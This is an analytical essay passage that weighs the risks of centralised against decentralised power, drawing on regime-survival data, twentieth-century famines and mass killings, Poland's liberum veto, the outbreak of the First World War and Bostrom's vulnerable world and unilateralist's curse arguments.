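Taleb deserves some credit for his warning about Syria. In *The Black Swan* (2007), four years before the Syrian war began, he wrote that Syria and Saudi Arabia faced a larger risk of chaos than Italy did. The war killed around half a million people, and rebels finally drove out President Bashar al-Assad in an offensive that lasted less than two weeks.

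Saudi Arabia had a severe test soon after the essay appeared. Taleb and Treverton had written that a $30 fall in the price of a barrel of oil would hurt it far more than twice as much as a $15 fall. Between mid-2014 and early 2016, the price fell by more than $80. The government ran large deficits and spent some of its reserves, but the royal family stayed in power. Bahrain needed a $10 billion rescue from its neighbours in 2018, and Egypt relied on international loans and money from the Gulf.

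All four "fragile" regimes survived the eleven years to the end of 2025, which isn't especially surprising. If the two monarchies had a 2% chance of falling each year and the other two had the average 4.9%, all four would survive about one time in five. If "fragile" meant a 10% chance of falling each year, all four would survive only about one time in a hundred. Their survival is therefore evidence against the idea that they were much more likely to fall than other dictatorships, but it doesn't show that they were unusually strong.

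Taleb could object that he never predicted when dictatorships would fall. In *Risk and Robustness*, he compares a fragile country to a weak bridge, and argues that an engineer should strengthen the bridge rather than guess which truck will bring it down. This is good advice for bridges because engineers can measure a bridge's strength before any truck arrives. But if a country can still be called fragile however many shocks it survives, no outcome could prove the claim wrong.

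Venezuela shows why it matters whether a prediction of fragility refers to the country, its ruler or the ruling group. The economy shrank by roughly three-quarters in less than a decade and more than seven million people left. That was the fragility that mattered most to Venezuelans, but Nicolás Maduro remained president until American forces captured him in January 2026. His vice-president, Delcy Rodríguez, then became acting president, and much of the ruling group remained at first.

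Lebanon's economy also collapsed. The government defaulted on its foreign debt in 2020, the currency eventually lost more than 98% of its value, and many people could not withdraw their savings from the banks. In August 2020, badly stored ammonium nitrate exploded in Beirut's port and killed more than 200 people. The presidency was vacant from October 2022 to January 2025. Lebanon did not return to full-scale civil war, so its political system could still be called robust, but only in the sense that Venezuela's could.

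Taleb and Treverton should have recognised Lebanon's fragility from their own criteria. They called debt perhaps the most critical source of fragility, and public debt in both Lebanon and Italy already exceeded 130% of annual output. They marked Japan down for its debt but did not mention Italy's, so their verdicts may reflect their general impressions of each country more than consistent use of their five criteria.

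Italy is still a democracy, as they expected. Nord and colleagues class it as a liberal democracy but list it among the countries that have recently started to become less democratic. Taleb told Knowledge at Wharton that Italy had changed regime 60 times since the Second World War. By Geddes and colleagues' definition of a regime, these were changes of government under the same rules.

The essay's verdict on the former Soviet states was its weakest, because they have so little in common. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have remained liberal democracies. Russia had seized Crimea from Ukraine before the essay appeared, and in 2022 it began the largest war in Europe since 1945. Protesters forced out the leaders of Armenia in 2018 and Kyrgyzstan in 2020, and Azerbaijan fought Armenia twice over Nagorno-Karabakh. Being invaded by a neighbour is also weak evidence about a country's internal fragility,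 although its ability to withstand the invasion might be better evidence.

### Warning signs

Paul Stares, an expert on conflict prevention at the Council on Foreign Relations, raised some of these problems in "Warning Signs", a 2015 reply in *Foreign Affairs*. He argued that the five criteria would not have distinguished Syria from Lebanon before 2011. Syria had a fairly diverse economy and little foreign debt, while Lebanon's foreign debt was growing. Syria had also survived an uprising in 1982 and a difficult succession when Assad's father died in 2000. Stares thought Syria's main weakness was that a religious minority governed it, and that drought and the war in neighbouring Iraq had made things worse.

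He warned that Lebanon's resilience might not last, because some things break under accumulated stress rather than a sudden shock. He also noted that Egypt's return to military rule could be a sign of resilience, not fragility, and that Gulf money might keep the generals in power for a long time. He seems to have been right on both points.

Stares also found the categories too vague to use. An official who hears that Russia is "somewhere between moderately fragile and fragile" does not know how likely the country is to break down, or what to do about it. Dozens of countries give cause for concern, and governments have to decide which to deal with first.

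Stares argued instead that if nobody can reliably say which countries will collapse, governments should prepare for the collapses that would do the most harm. Cannon similarly considered the damage as well as the chance of a fall when replying to the critic. Stares particularly disliked the essay's closing suggestion that China would be better off in the long run if its crisis came sooner, because a collapse there could be a disaster for many other countries too.

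### When the regime falls but dictatorship continues

In the data of Geddes and colleagues, only about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies brought down the regime, and more than half of those led to another autocracy. So fewer than one in four changes of dictator led to democracy. The common claim that another dictatorship replaces about half of fallen dictatorships is roughly right, though half is slightly too low for 1946 to 2010 as a whole.

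If we treat democracy as decentralised rule, *q* in the earlier model is therefore about one half. With *h* at 4.9%, centralised rule would have about a 2.5% chance of ending each year, and half of all periods of dictatorship would end within 28 years. That matches the median found with Polity's scores, so the model's simple treatment of successors seems reasonable for this period.

The chance of another dictatorship depends heavily on the type of regime that fell. Over the whole period, only military regimes were more likely to be followed by democracy than by another autocracy. Personalist regimes were less likely than party regimes to be followed by democracy. Monarchies were the least likely to fall in a given year, but the most likely to be followed by another dictatorship when they did. Of the eight countries where a monarchy ended, only Nepal became a democracy, and in Yemen, Ethiopia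 and Afghanistan the overthrow led to a long civil war.

Fewer than one in five dictatorships that were forced out gave way to democracy, compared with nearly three-quarters of those that ended through elections or rule changes by insiders. This doesn't prove that force prevents democracy, because personalist rulers usually have to be forced out, and they often leave behind no independent party or professional army that could help run a new system.

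Democracy replaced fallen dictatorships more often after the Cold War than before. Using the record since 1990, Geddes and colleagues calculated that, other things being equal, Tunisia and Egypt each had a 67% chance of democracy after the uprisings of 2011, and Libya and Yemen each had a 50% chance. They warned that violence during the uprisings made the real chances lower.

Only Tunisia became a democracy, and its president dismissed the government and suspended parliament in 2021. At the end of 2025, Nord and colleagues classed Tunisia and Egypt as electoral autocracies, and Libya and Yemen as closed autocracies, which have no real multiparty elections for the executive. If the four original estimates had been right and independent of one another, the chance of at most one country becoming a democracy would have been about 19%. That chance is too high for the outcome to discredit the estimates,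 but Tunisia's relapse is a problem for any model in which decentralised rule is permanent once it begins.

Two members of the Assad family ruled Syria as dictators for a total of 54 years, nearly four times the median for an autocratic regime. Ahmed al-Sharaa, who led the main rebel group, became interim president in January 2025. A temporary constitution gave him broad powers for a five-year transition, including the right to appoint a third of the new parliament. Elections may eventually follow, but a year after Assad fled, V-Dem still classed Syria as a closed autocracy.

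## How much damage has centralised power done before it ended?

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement led by Pol Pot, ruled Cambodia for less than four years, about a quarter as long as the median modern dictatorship. In that time, roughly a fifth of the population died. People died so fast that the regime's short duration did little to limit the damage.

The table compares Cambodia with four other episodes. The figures for Cambodia and the two famines are excess deaths, meaning deaths beyond the number expected in ordinary years.

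| | Regime in power | Worst years | Deaths | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khmer Rouge Cambodia | 1975–79 | Throughout | 1.2–2.8 million | About 21% |
| Nazi Germany | 1933–45 | 1941–45 | 5.1–6 million Jews; 11–17 million civilians and prisoners in all | 55–65% of Europe's Jews |
| Soviet famine | 1917–91 (Stalin until 1953) | 1931–33 | 4.6–8.7 million | 3–5% |
| Soviet Terror | As above | 1937–38 | 0.7–1.2 million | 0.4–0.7% |
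| China's famine | Since 1949 (Mao until 1976) | 1959–61 | 16.5–45 million | 2.5–7% |

These episodes, among the worst of the twentieth century, show how much damage centralised rule can do. They are not typical, since most of the 280 regimes that Geddes and colleagues counted did nothing on this scale.

The ranges are wide because nobody kept a reliable count at the time. For Cambodia, Heuveline (2015), in *The boundaries of genocide*, took the population beforehand, added births, subtracted the deaths that would have happened anyway, adjusted for migration, and compared the result with the population afterwards. The shortfall was his estimate of the additional deaths. Because every input is uncertain, he varied them all within plausible limits, and got a median of 1.9 million deaths with a 95% interval of 1.2 to 2.8 million.

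Experts working for the Khmer Rouge tribunal estimated that 1.75 to 2.2 million people died in Cambodia under the regime, 800,000 to 1.3 million of them by violence, according to Cambodia Tribunal Monitor's *KRT Releases Demographic Survey Results* (2010). Earlier estimates ran from 741,000 to more than 3.3 million. The lowest came from a calculation that ignored age and sex, and the highest from a government that added up reports of deaths without checking for duplicates.

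*Stalin and Our Times* (Harrison, 2005) cites a death toll of 4.6 to 8.5 million for the Soviet famine, with about 5.7 million the most likely figure. Ukrainian demographers have since put it at 8.7 million. They estimate that Kazakhstan lost 22.4% of its people, Ukraine 13.3% and Russia 3.2%, according to the Kyiv Post. *Demography of a Man-Made Human Catastrophe* (Rudnytskyi, Levchuk and colleagues, 2015) counts 3.9 million excess deaths in Ukraine and another 600,000 births that never took place. About 3 million of those deaths, or around 14,000 a day, fell between January and July 1933, according to Ukrinform's *Holodomor killed 3 million Ukrainians in half a year*.

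The lower figure for the Terror, Stalin's mass arrests and executions of supposed enemies, comes from police records of about 682,000 executions. Higher figures add deaths in camps and custody. The total for Nazi Germany depends mainly on how many of the Soviet civilians who starved under occupation it includes. Epidemiologists might narrow some of these ranges, but they have hardly studied genocide, as Tammes (2022) points out in *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide*.

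### How the fertile regions of China starved

The famine during China's Great Leap Forward killed more people than any other in history. The Great Leap Forward was Mao Zedong's campaign to industrialise the country rapidly while reorganising the countryside into communes. About 80% of the population worked in agriculture. The government banned private grain stores and private trade, fed peasants from communal kitchens and stopped them from moving away. If a commune's grain ran out, its members had no other source of food.

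Local leaders' careers depended on good results, and many of them reported harvests far larger than the real ones. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward in a private letter to Mao. Mao circulated the letter, dismissed Peng and began a campaign against anyone suspected of similar doubts. That year's harvest per person fell by about 15%, but the government raised the share it collected by more than a quarter. The communes' stores ran out early in 1960, and deaths peaked that spring.

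Meng, Qian and Yared (2015), in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961*, argue that the poor harvest and the amount the government took, which most historians have blamed for the famine, can't fully explain it. They calculate that the 1959 harvest, after the government had taken its share, still left rural people with about 2,330 calories each per day, when they needed about 800 to stay alive and 1,870 to do heavy work. The official figures may be wrong, but the government would have had to take 73% of the harvest, three or four times what it reported, to push the average below survival level.

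So some villages must have had far less food than others. Death rates were higher in provinces that grew *more* food per person, a pattern that appears only in the famine years.

Meng and colleagues think the explanation lies in how the government set its quotas. It predicted each region's harvest from previous ones, left the peasants enough grain to keep working and took the rest, so it took a larger share from fertile regions. It could not easily change a quota once set, because the state was weak and communications were poor, and political tensions made these problems worse. The invented figures below show what happens if every harvest is a quarter smaller than predicted. Meng and colleagues assume that a person needs about 82 kilograms of grain a year to survive and 190 to do heavy work.

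| Kilograms of grain per person | Fertile region | Poor region |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted harvest | 480 | 280 |
| Quota, meant to leave 190 | 290 | 90 |
| Actual harvest | 360 | 210 |
| Left to eat | 70 | 120 |

If the regions have equal populations, there are 95 kilograms per person on average, enough for everyone to survive, but people in the fertile region starve. If officials could have changed the quotas after the harvest, they could have taken 170 kilograms from the fertile region and 20 from the poor one, leaving 190 in each. The cities would then have received half as much grain.

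To test this explanation, Meng and colleagues compared 19 provinces. They didn't trust the harvest figures from the Leap, so they estimated production from the weather, the suitability of the land and the size of the rural population. They measured the gap between this estimate and the harvest that planners would have predicted. Provinces with a bigger gap had higher death rates, even after allowing for how zealously each carried out the Leap's policies.

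Individual counties have no death records, so the county-level evidence comes from the 1990 census. Counties better suited to growing grain had fewer surviving residents born around the time of the famine.

By their rough calculation, inflexible quotas account for 32 to 43% of the deaths, which leaves more than half to other causes. They cite Kung and Chen, who attribute about 16% to radical provincial leaders who collected too much grain.

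The central government did not respond systematically until the summer of 1960, when a large proportion of the victims were already dead. It then cut rations in the cities, sent workers back to their villages and let households cook for themselves and grow their own sweet potatoes. It sometimes ignored illegal grain trading. The next harvest was also poor, because the peasants were weak and had eaten much of the seed. The famine ended in 1961, after the government sent large amounts of grain to the countryside, ran down 30 million tons of reserves and became a net importer of grain.

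Most of these measures needed only a decision from the centre, but nobody outside the leadership could force one, and peasants who reported hunger risked being accused of hiding grain. Once the leaders changed their minds, no one could obstruct them. They kept quotas much lower from then on, and China has not had another famine.

The Chinese Communist Party survived by blaming the weather and corrupt officials, and it let peasants punish some of their local leaders. The harm a regime does can end while the regime stays in power. In the earlier model, each year in power causes a steady amount of recoverable harm, but in China most of the deaths came in a short period, and the regime itself eventually stopped them.

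### Do elections and newspapers prevent famine?

The economist Amartya Sen thinks a democracy with a free press would have stopped such a famine much sooner. Newspapers report hunger early, and an elected government that ignores it risks losing the next election. India, for example, had repeated famines under British rule but none on that scale after independence in 1947, although it was still poor and sometimes very short of food. Sen even claims that no functioning democracy has ever had a famine.

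Critics have offered several counterexamples. Sudan had an elected government in 1988, when famine killed perhaps 250,000 people in the south. In Malawi, hunger killed at least several hundred people in 2002 after an elected government sold the national grain reserve. Researchers still disagree about how many people died in the Indian state of Bihar in 1966–67. About a million people died in Ireland in the 1840s under a parliament in London and a fairly free press, though very few Irish people could vote.

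Sen's defenders can reply that Sudan's democracy was not functioning, since there was a civil war, or that Malawi's crisis was too small to count as a famine. But if every exception leads to a stricter definition, the claim becomes impossible to refute, just as it would if every failure of decentralised power counted as fragmentation. A weaker claim is easier to defend. No country with competitive elections and votes for all adults has had a famine that killed anything like as many people as China's. (Sudan's killed about 1% of its population, though, which is not so far below the lowest estimate for China.)

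Sudan also suggests why elections sometimes fail to protect people. The government in Khartoum was fighting rebels in the south and did not need southerners' votes to stay in office. Elections protected only the people whose support the government needed, and Cannon's idea of making the powerful depend on cooperation has the same limit.

Meng and colleagues agree with Sen that famines usually have more to do with how people distribute food than with how much there is. In Bengal in 1943, landless labourers starved partly because they could not afford food from elsewhere. Unlike quotas, though, markets would normally leave people hungriest where the harvest was worst. More than 60% of twentieth-century famine deaths were in economies without markets, mostly in China and the Soviet Union.

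Judging governments by famine also makes democracies look better than they are. Sen and the economist Jean Drèze calculated that India's ordinary death rate exceeded China's by enough to cause more extra deaths every eight years than China's entire famine. Newspapers publicise sudden disasters well but seem much worse at keeping attention on children who are always underfed.

### Murder and manslaughter

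The victims of the Terror and the Holocaust were killed deliberately, but it is less clear how many of the famine victims were. Harrison uses English law's distinction between murder and manslaughter to suggest that deaths under Hitler were mainly murder and deaths under Stalin mainly manslaughter. On this view the Soviet famine resulted from bad policies and a slow response to reports of hunger, and there is no good evidence that Stalin wanted millions of people to starve.

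Later evidence from Ukraine makes it hard to describe much of the Soviet famine of 1932–33 as error. *The Political-Economic Causes of the Soviet Great Famine, 1932–33* finds that death rates were higher where ethnic Ukrainians made up more of the population, both between provinces and between districts of the same province. By its rough calculation, bias against Ukrainians explains up to 77% of famine deaths in Russia, Ukraine and Belarus together, and up to 92% in Ukraine. This doesn't settle what Stalin intended, because officials can discriminate against people without meaning to kill them.

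Error is not necessarily a more reassuring explanation than murder. Harrison recalls that in the 1970s and 1980s, defenders of the Soviet system found it easier to admit that Stalin was a murderer than that the system had killed millions by mistake. They could blame the murders on one dead man, but they believed in central planning because it was supposed to make fewer mistakes than markets.

In the dictator's dilemma, fear keeps the truth from the ruler. He may also have reasons to ignore the truth when it reaches him, and so leave his mistakes uncorrected. Harrison argues that if a ruler responds to news in a predictable way, his subordinates will give him whatever news produces the decision they want. He therefore has some reason to distrust good information and to act erratically. A reputation for not caring about losses also helps him, because it makes his threats more believable. This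 could be why Stalin persisted with repressive policies in the grain market after they had failed.

Scholars also disagree about how much of the violence helped these rulers keep power. In *The totalitarian threat*, the economist Bryan Caplan writes that brutal governments such as those of Russia, Germany and China killed more than 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, and that they needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. He argues that most of it was meant to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. Harrison, drawing on Wintrobe, thinks more of it may have been useful. A ruler who wants as much power as possible will keep repressing people past the point where their loyalty peaks, because he would rather punish some supporters than miss an enemy.

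The distinction between malice and error matters more for irrecoverable loss. Hardly any ruler has wanted to kill everyone, since that would include his family, his followers and himself, but a ruler can cause a disaster without intending to. The Chinese case shows how long a mistake can continue when nobody can stop it.

### Better rulers and worse ones

Some autocracies have done very well. South Korea's output per person more than tripled between 1961 and 1979 under General Park Chung-hee. Singapore's rose about sixfold between 1960 and 1990, with Lee Kuan Yew as prime minister and a single party winning every election. A fair test of centralised power needs more than a few chosen cases, because one could cite these countries in its favour or Cambodia against it.

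A failing economy is often the reason a leader loses power, so comparing the economy before and after every change of leader would not be a fair test either. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided this problem by studying only leaders who died in office from natural causes or accidents, since the timing of these deaths should have little to do with the economy. They found 57 suitable deaths since the Second World War. For each one, they compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, and checked whether the change was unusually large for that country.

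Changes in economic growth were unusually large after the deaths of autocrats, but not after the deaths of democratic leaders. Jones and Olken estimate that replacing an average autocrat with one who is one standard deviation better, or better than about five in six, raises annual growth by 2.1 percentage points. After ten years, that would make the country 23% richer than it would otherwise have been. The effect was strongest where no political parties or legislature restrained the ruler. In China, one of their most striking examples, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao, which doubles incomes in about 41 years, and 5.9% afterwards, which doubles them in 12.

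When an autocrat died, growth became much faster in some countries and much slower in others, with no consistent direction. The result is therefore evidence about the range of outcomes, not the average. It also doesn't let us rank individual rulers with much confidence. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that few leaders have had an effect on growth that statisticians can reliably distinguish from chance.

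*Autocracy and Variation in Economic Development Outcomes*, which covers more than 180 polities since 1789, finds that growth varies more among autocracies than among democracies. Economists call this the autocratic gamble.

One possible explanation is that some autocrats care about their people and others only about themselves. Millemaci, Monteforte and Temple (2025) tested this in *Have Autocrats Governed for the Long Term?* by scoring more than 100 countries on things a caring and far-sighted government would provide, such as health and education. If the explanation were right, autocracies' scores should also vary widely, and the best autocracies should do at least as well as the best democracies. But for any given score, a larger share of democracies than of autocracies had reached it. Singapore scores well, but few other autocracies do.

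Millemaci and colleagues conclude that fast-growing autocracies probably owe their growth to rulers who had something to gain from it. Park, for example, needed an industrial economy to compete with North Korea. If so, the good outcomes are less dependable, because a ruler's interests can change and his successor's may differ.

The worst economic outcomes under centralised power are also further from the average than one might think. Kunal Sen, Pritchett and colleagues (2016) found in *Democracy versus dictatorship?* that democracies do not always grow faster during a boom but are likely to avoid the largest collapses. *Political Institutions and Output Collapses* (2023) likewise links autocracy to a greater risk of long slumps.

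A wider spread matters most for extreme outcomes. Suppose that two groups of countries both grow by 2% a year on average, and that growth rates in each group follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points in the first group and 3 points in the second. The chance that a country's economy shrinks by more than 4% a year is about 3 in 100,000 in the first group and 1 in 44 in the second, so doubling the spread makes this outcome about 700 times as likely. Real growth rates don't follow a bell curve exactly, but someone who mainly wants to avoid disaster should worry about the spread even if the average is good.

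The risk varies between kinds of autocracy. *The Personalist Penalty* (Blattman, Gehlbach and Yu, 2025) separates personalist regimes from those with stronger institutions. The Harris School of Public Policy (2025), where Gehlbach teaches, reports that personalist regimes did worse economically than both democracies and other dictatorships. Personalist regimes also tend to be short-lived, so the kind of centralised power that best fits the critic's description also seems to be especially damaging.

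### What kept the damage from spreading

Foreign armies stopped the killing in Cambodia and in Nazi-occupied Europe. Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978, after the Khmer Rouge had attacked Vietnamese villages across the border, and took Phnom Penh within two weeks. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941, and the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and their allies took almost four years to defeat it. No foreign power intervened in the other three cases, which ended when the rulers changed course. Stalin halted the Terror in November 1938, blamed his police chief and later had him shot.

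Rivals were therefore essential in two of the five cases, and a centralised power that governed the whole world would have no rivals. Vietnam didn't invade to save Cambodians, and it might have left the Khmer Rouge alone if they had killed only their own people.

Borders limited the harm in some ways and increased it in others. Famine in Ukraine did not spread to Poland. But in January 1933 the Soviet government barred peasants from leaving Ukraine to look for food, and many might have survived if they could have left. Borders also did nothing to protect people once an army had crossed them. Only about half a million of Europe's nine and a half million Jews lived in Germany when Hitler took power, and most of the Jews killed in the Holocaust came from other countries.

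The available weapons also limited how much damage a ruler could do. Harrison points out that until 1945 nobody could cause mass destruction by accident or with a single order, because it required an army of millions. Stalin could raise such an army because he ruled about 160 million people, or 8% of the world's population. Harrison suspects that a dictator like Stalin who took power in a small country today would invest in nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. These require laboratories and scientists more than huge factories, and technical progress keeps reducing the cost of destruction. If Harrison is right, a country's size has become a less reliable guide to how much harm its ruler can do.

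### What outlasted the regimes

Population totals recovered quickly. By official figures, China had more people at the end of 1962 than before the famine, and Cambodia's population grew from about 8 million in 1975 to more than 11 million by 1998. But a population can recover without anyone who lost their family being any better off. China's 1990 census still showed a shortage of people in their late twenties and early thirties because of the famine.

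Skills and institutions took longer to replace. The Khmer Rouge left Cambodia with very few doctors and destroyed almost all of its school system, so people who were children under Pol Pot had less schooling as adults. Three of the regime's leaders were still on trial more than thirty years after it fell.

Some peoples suffered permanent losses. Hitler's regime lasted only twelve years, but there are still fewer Jews in the world than there were in 1939, and the Yiddish-speaking towns of Poland and Lithuania are gone. The Soviet famine killed more than a third of all Kazakhs and left the survivors a minority in their own republic until the 1990s. These losses do not meet the definition of irrecoverable loss, because humanity as a whole survived them.

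### What a record without a catastrophe can prove

None of these regimes came close to destroying humanity. Even the highest estimate for China's famine amounts to about 1.5% of the world's population at the time. But this record doesn't measure *r*, the yearly chance of irrecoverable loss under centralised rule, because neither Mao in 1960 nor Pol Pot in 1975 had the means to kill everyone.

The relevant record is much shorter. The Soviet Union had nuclear weapons for its last 42 years, and China has had them for 62, a total of 104 years for the two most powerful one-party states. If *r* had been 5% a year in each, the chance of getting through all 104 years without an irrecoverable loss would have been about 1 in 207. With *r* at 0.5% it would have been 59%, and with *r* at 0.05%, 95%.

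The record is therefore fairly good evidence against the highest of these figures, though it is weaker than it looks, because nobody would be here to count the years if one of those states had caused human extinction. It also barely helps to distinguish between the rates in the earlier table, 0.5% for centralised rule and 0.05% for decentralised rule. The United States has had nuclear weapons for 81 years without causing an irrecoverable loss either, so the record doesn't show which kind of rule is safer in this respect.

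We can learn more from history about how such a loss might happen. Mao and Stalin both persisted with policies that were killing millions, and those around them were unable or afraid to make them stop. Both had time to change course because famine kills over months and leaves most people alive. China's leaders took at least half a year to respond, and more than 600 million people were still alive when they did. A ruler who made a comparable mistake with an engineered disease might not have that long to correct it.

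## When is decentralised power more dangerous?

Decentralised rule is sometimes more dangerous than centralised rule, though most of the examples in the earlier model rest on the assumption that it is safer. People who share power may be unable to act when they need to, or may go to war with one another. The more of them there are, the more likely it is that one will do something the others can't undo.

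### A parliament that one member could stop

Poland-Lithuania was the largest state in Europe in the sixteenth century. Its nobles, about a tenth of the population, elected the king and sent deputies to a parliament called the Sejm. All nobles counted as equals, so the Sejm could pass a law only if nobody objected. From the middle of the seventeenth century, any deputy could use the *liberum veto* to end a session and cancel everything it had already passed.

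At first, other deputies could often persuade or frighten an objector into giving way. But in 1669 a deputy from Kyiv broke up a session before it finished its work, and in 1688 a session ended before the deputies had even elected a speaker. Russia and Prussia discovered that bribing a deputy was a cheap way to stop a neighbour from strengthening itself. Between 1734 and 1763, only one session passed any laws.

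Poland-Lithuania fell behind. In 1717, under Russian pressure, the Sejm limited the army to 24,000 men, while Prussia, with far fewer people, had about 80,000 soldiers by 1740. Grain prices in different Polish towns tended to converge when an active Sejm was harmonising taxes and measures, and drifted apart when it stopped. In 1772 Russia, Prussia and Austria took nearly a third of the country, and by 1795 they had taken the rest. Poland and Lithuania did not become independent again until 1918.

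Many historians consider the veto a major cause of the partitions, but it can't explain all of the paralysis. Of about 150 sessions between 1573 and 1763, 53 passed nothing, and the historian Jacek Jędruch attributes only 32 of those failures to the veto. Deputies could also avoid the veto by declaring a "confederated" session, in which it did not apply.

The simple account also fits poorly with the order of events. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of 3 May 1791, Russia invaded the next year, and the last two partitions followed. So the neighbours destroyed Poland while it was recovering from its paralysis. The veto is more to blame for Poland's failure, over the previous century, to build an army strong enough to make them hesitate.

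The veto did restrain kings, and Poland was unusually tolerant while religious wars devastated much of Europe. John C. Calhoun, the American politician who wanted a veto for the slaveholding South, cited Poland as an example. Bryan Caplan remarks in *Calhoun's Defense of Poland's Unanimity Rule* that the system lasted about as long as the United States has so far. But deputies used the veto sparingly for a long part of that time, and only about 120 years passed between the session of 1669 and the constitution that abolished the veto.

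### Warlords and great powers

China's last imperial dynasty fell in 1912, and a general, Yuan Shikai, became president. After he died in 1916, army commanders took over the provinces and fought one another until 1928, when one government reunited most of the country, at least in name. The number of soldiers rose from roughly half a million to two million. To pay them, commanders forced peasants to grow opium and, in parts of Sichuan, collected land tax decades in advance. When drought struck the north-west at the end of the 1920s, perhaps several million people died, partly because the armies had taken grain and railway wagons.

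China's warlord period was fragmentation rather than decentralisation, because the warlords didn't obey any shared rules for long. But people whose central government is collapsing can't choose which of the two they get. However, the central government that ended China's divisions in 1949 later caused the famine of 1959–61, which probably killed far more people than the warlords did.

Europe in 1914 is a harder case for defenders of decentralised power, because its great powers had a shared way of settling disputes, though a weak one. They had used conferences for this since 1815, and one in London had helped keep the Balkan wars of 1912–13 from spreading. Britain proposed another in July 1914, when Austria-Hungary was threatening Serbia. Germany refused, and nobody could make it attend. Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July, and a week later Germany, Russia, France and Britain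 were fighting too. The war killed nine or ten million soldiers and millions of civilians.

The alliances turned a local quarrel into a general war, as in the earlier calculation where any one centre's failure spreads to all five. Military planning made this worse because generals thought whoever mobilised late would lose, so each country's precautions looked like preparations for an attack.

Centralised power arguably shares the blame for the First World War, since small groups around three emperors made the first decisions, but elected governments in France and Britain didn't prevent it either. A single government for all of Europe would have had no rivals to mobilise against, though it might have had civil wars instead. China was under one government when the Taiping rebellion began in the 1850s, and that war killed perhaps twenty million people or more.

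### When one actor is enough

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. In reality, a bomb requires several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which only states have managed to produce. He thinks that if anyone could make one at home, many cities would be destroyed by extortionists, fanatics and people who wanted to see what would happen.

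Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from breaking the law. The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too.

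Bostrom defines devastation as anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. This is a lower bar than irrecoverable loss, though he also mentions a stricter version of the hypothesis about extinction and other permanent losses. He claims only that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, not that it is true.

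He distinguishes four kinds of vulnerability:

| | Example | Who does the damage | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Home-made nuclear bombs | A few people who want destruction | Policing that stops them beforehand |
| Type 2a | Nuclear weapons that reward whoever strikes first | Powerful states that fear one another | Global governance |
| Type 2b | Global warming of 15 or 20 degrees | A great many people, each doing slight harm | Global governance, sometimes with more policing |
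| Type 0 | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | People who believe it is safe | Neither, though caution might help |

The generals of 1914 faced a milder version of Type 2a. Type 0 is not an argument against decentralised power, because a single world authority would make the same mistake.

Type 1 is the strongest argument for central control. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would destroy a city if it were easy, and that punishment would not deter them. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. He guesses that halving that number would reduce the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many such people it would take to devastate civilisation, and the remaining 4,000 may be enough.

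To show what prevention might require, he describes a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a camera and microphone around the neck. Software checks the recordings for suspicious behaviour, and officers can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that at $140 per person per year, this would cost less than 1% of world output. A country that refused to take part, perhaps to protect privacy, would endanger everyone else, so global governance would also have to make every country comply.

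Bostrom argues that governments cannot safely wait until a threat appears, because such a system would take years to build and a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours. He also does not trust governments to cooperate in time, since the superpowers never got rid of their nuclear weapons even though both accepted that the danger was real. In terms of the earlier model, a Type 1 discovery would suddenly raise *s*, the yearly risk under decentralised rule, and centralised power might then be safer.

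Strong government at home does little to prevent war between states, though, and may make it worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on states that were very good at taxation, conscription and propaganda.

### Good intentions and many decision-makers

Many independent actors can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian landowner, imported a dozen or two rabbits to hunt and to remind him of home. Many other people could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits' descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

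Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) use this example in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* to illustrate what happens when several people can each take a step that affects everyone. The person most optimistic about the step will take it, and that person is often wrong.

Suppose that several countries could each cool the Earth by releasing particles into the atmosphere. The true value of doing this is −1, so nobody should. Each country makes its own estimate, with a random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A country goes ahead only if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1. The chance of that is about 16%. If *N* countries decide independently, the chance that at least one goes ahead is

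1 − 0.84^*N*

| Who decides | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead |
|---|---|
| One country | 16% |
| Any one of four | 50% |
| Any one of five | 58% |
| Any one of twenty | 97% |
| A majority of five | 3% |

The last row matters most for comparing kinds of rule. A single ruler makes the mistake much less often than five countries acting alone, but much more often than five countries that vote and accept the result. So the curse is a reason not to let each actor decide for everyone, but it doesn't support one-man rule. The vote works well only if the countries' errors are independent.

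Vetoes create the reverse problem, because they let one mistaken judgment block a good project. If a project is worth +1 and any one of five countries can block it, the chance that at least one will is again 58%. With a hundred deputies judging independently, an equally good bill would pass about once in 30 million attempts. Real deputies talked to one another, and most sessions of the Sejm did pass laws, but the calculation shows how little a foreign power needed to do to block legislation.

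When a vote isn't possible, each actor can compensate by being more cautious. Under Bostrom and colleagues' assumptions about how often projects are good or bad, each of four actors should go ahead only if its own estimate is above +1. That would reduce the chance of a mistake in the example from 50% to about 9%.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history may not support such deference. Many advances came from people who defied almost everyone around them. Daniel Ellsberg, for example, leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, though most others with access presumably thought he shouldn't. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on this admission to argue that unilateral action has usually been beneficial. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures. Even a good record is less reassuring when the next mistake could be irrecoverable, because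 past benefits can't make up for it.

### Iraq, Libya and Spain

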